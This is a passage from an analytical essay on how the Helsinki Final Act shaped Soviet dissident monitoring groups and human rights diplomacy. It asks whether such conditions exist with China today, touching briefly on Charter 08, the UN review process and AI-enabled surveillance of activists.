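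It is much safer to make the narrower claim that the Final Act changed how dissidents argued, gave them an audience, and made named prisoners a normal subject of diplomacy. It also gave reformers a standard they could use later. In 1990, after Orlov had served his seven years in the camps, a Russian court annulled his conviction, partly because he had criticised officials for breaking "specific points of international agreements on human rights".

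### What made it work where it did

Soviet repression was mostly harm by choice, so reassurance about Western intentions would not have ended it. In the earlier numerical example, a government that valued repression for its own sake got 4 from an agreement and 5 without one. An extra benefit worth more than 1, such as recognition of its borders, would persuade it to sign. But if it receives the whole benefit on signing, it can keep that benefit and still do better by breaking its promise and repressing people. That was roughly Brezhnev's position in August 1975. The West regained some influence only because Moscow wanted more from it at Madrid and Vienna.

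Openly demanding a concession on rights can also backfire. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade terms conditional on freer emigration, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement in response. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, though much of the drop came before the law passed. It rose to a record 51,000 in 1979, when the Soviet government was hoping for better trade terms and a new arms treaty.

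Every signatory had the same public text and review meetings, but Romania produced few monitors and East Germany had no human rights movement until the 1980s. The difference was whether people could organise. Orlov's group became known abroad in the nine months between its founding and his arrest.

### The same conditions today

China wants some things from Washington, above all looser export limits on advanced chips. But it has itself restricted purchases of American chips, which suggests that it would concede less for them than Brezhnev would for recognition of Europe's postwar borders. Taiwan would be a closer equivalent to those borders, but no decent bargain could trade away the rights of the 23 million people there.

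A public text would be easy to write, but Chinese censors could remove discussion of it within minutes. Chinese activists have already tried the approach. In December 2008 about 300 people signed Charter 08, modelled on Charter 77. Police detained one of its main authors, Liu Xiaobo, two days before it appeared. He received an eleven-year sentence and died in custody in 2017.

The UN reviews every member's human rights record about every five years, but the review is weak. Its January 2024 session on China gave more than 160 governments about 45 seconds each to speak. The Madrid meeting, by contrast, lasted almost three years, and the Soviet Union wanted something from it. The new US–China talks on AI are also recurring, but human rights are not among their announced subjects.

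AI surveillance would probably make monitoring groups harder to form, because a language model reading private messages could find people who were still discussing whether to start one. Identifying the members of existing groups would be a smaller change, since the KGB knew who belonged to Orlov's group from the start. A model could also identify everyone who brought a group a complaint, and the police could warn far more than 43 people a day if software chose them and drafted the warnings. Researchers abroad can do some of the monitoring with satellite images, leaked files and procurement records, as they have in Xinjiang, but they still need people inside the country to tell them who is in prison and why.
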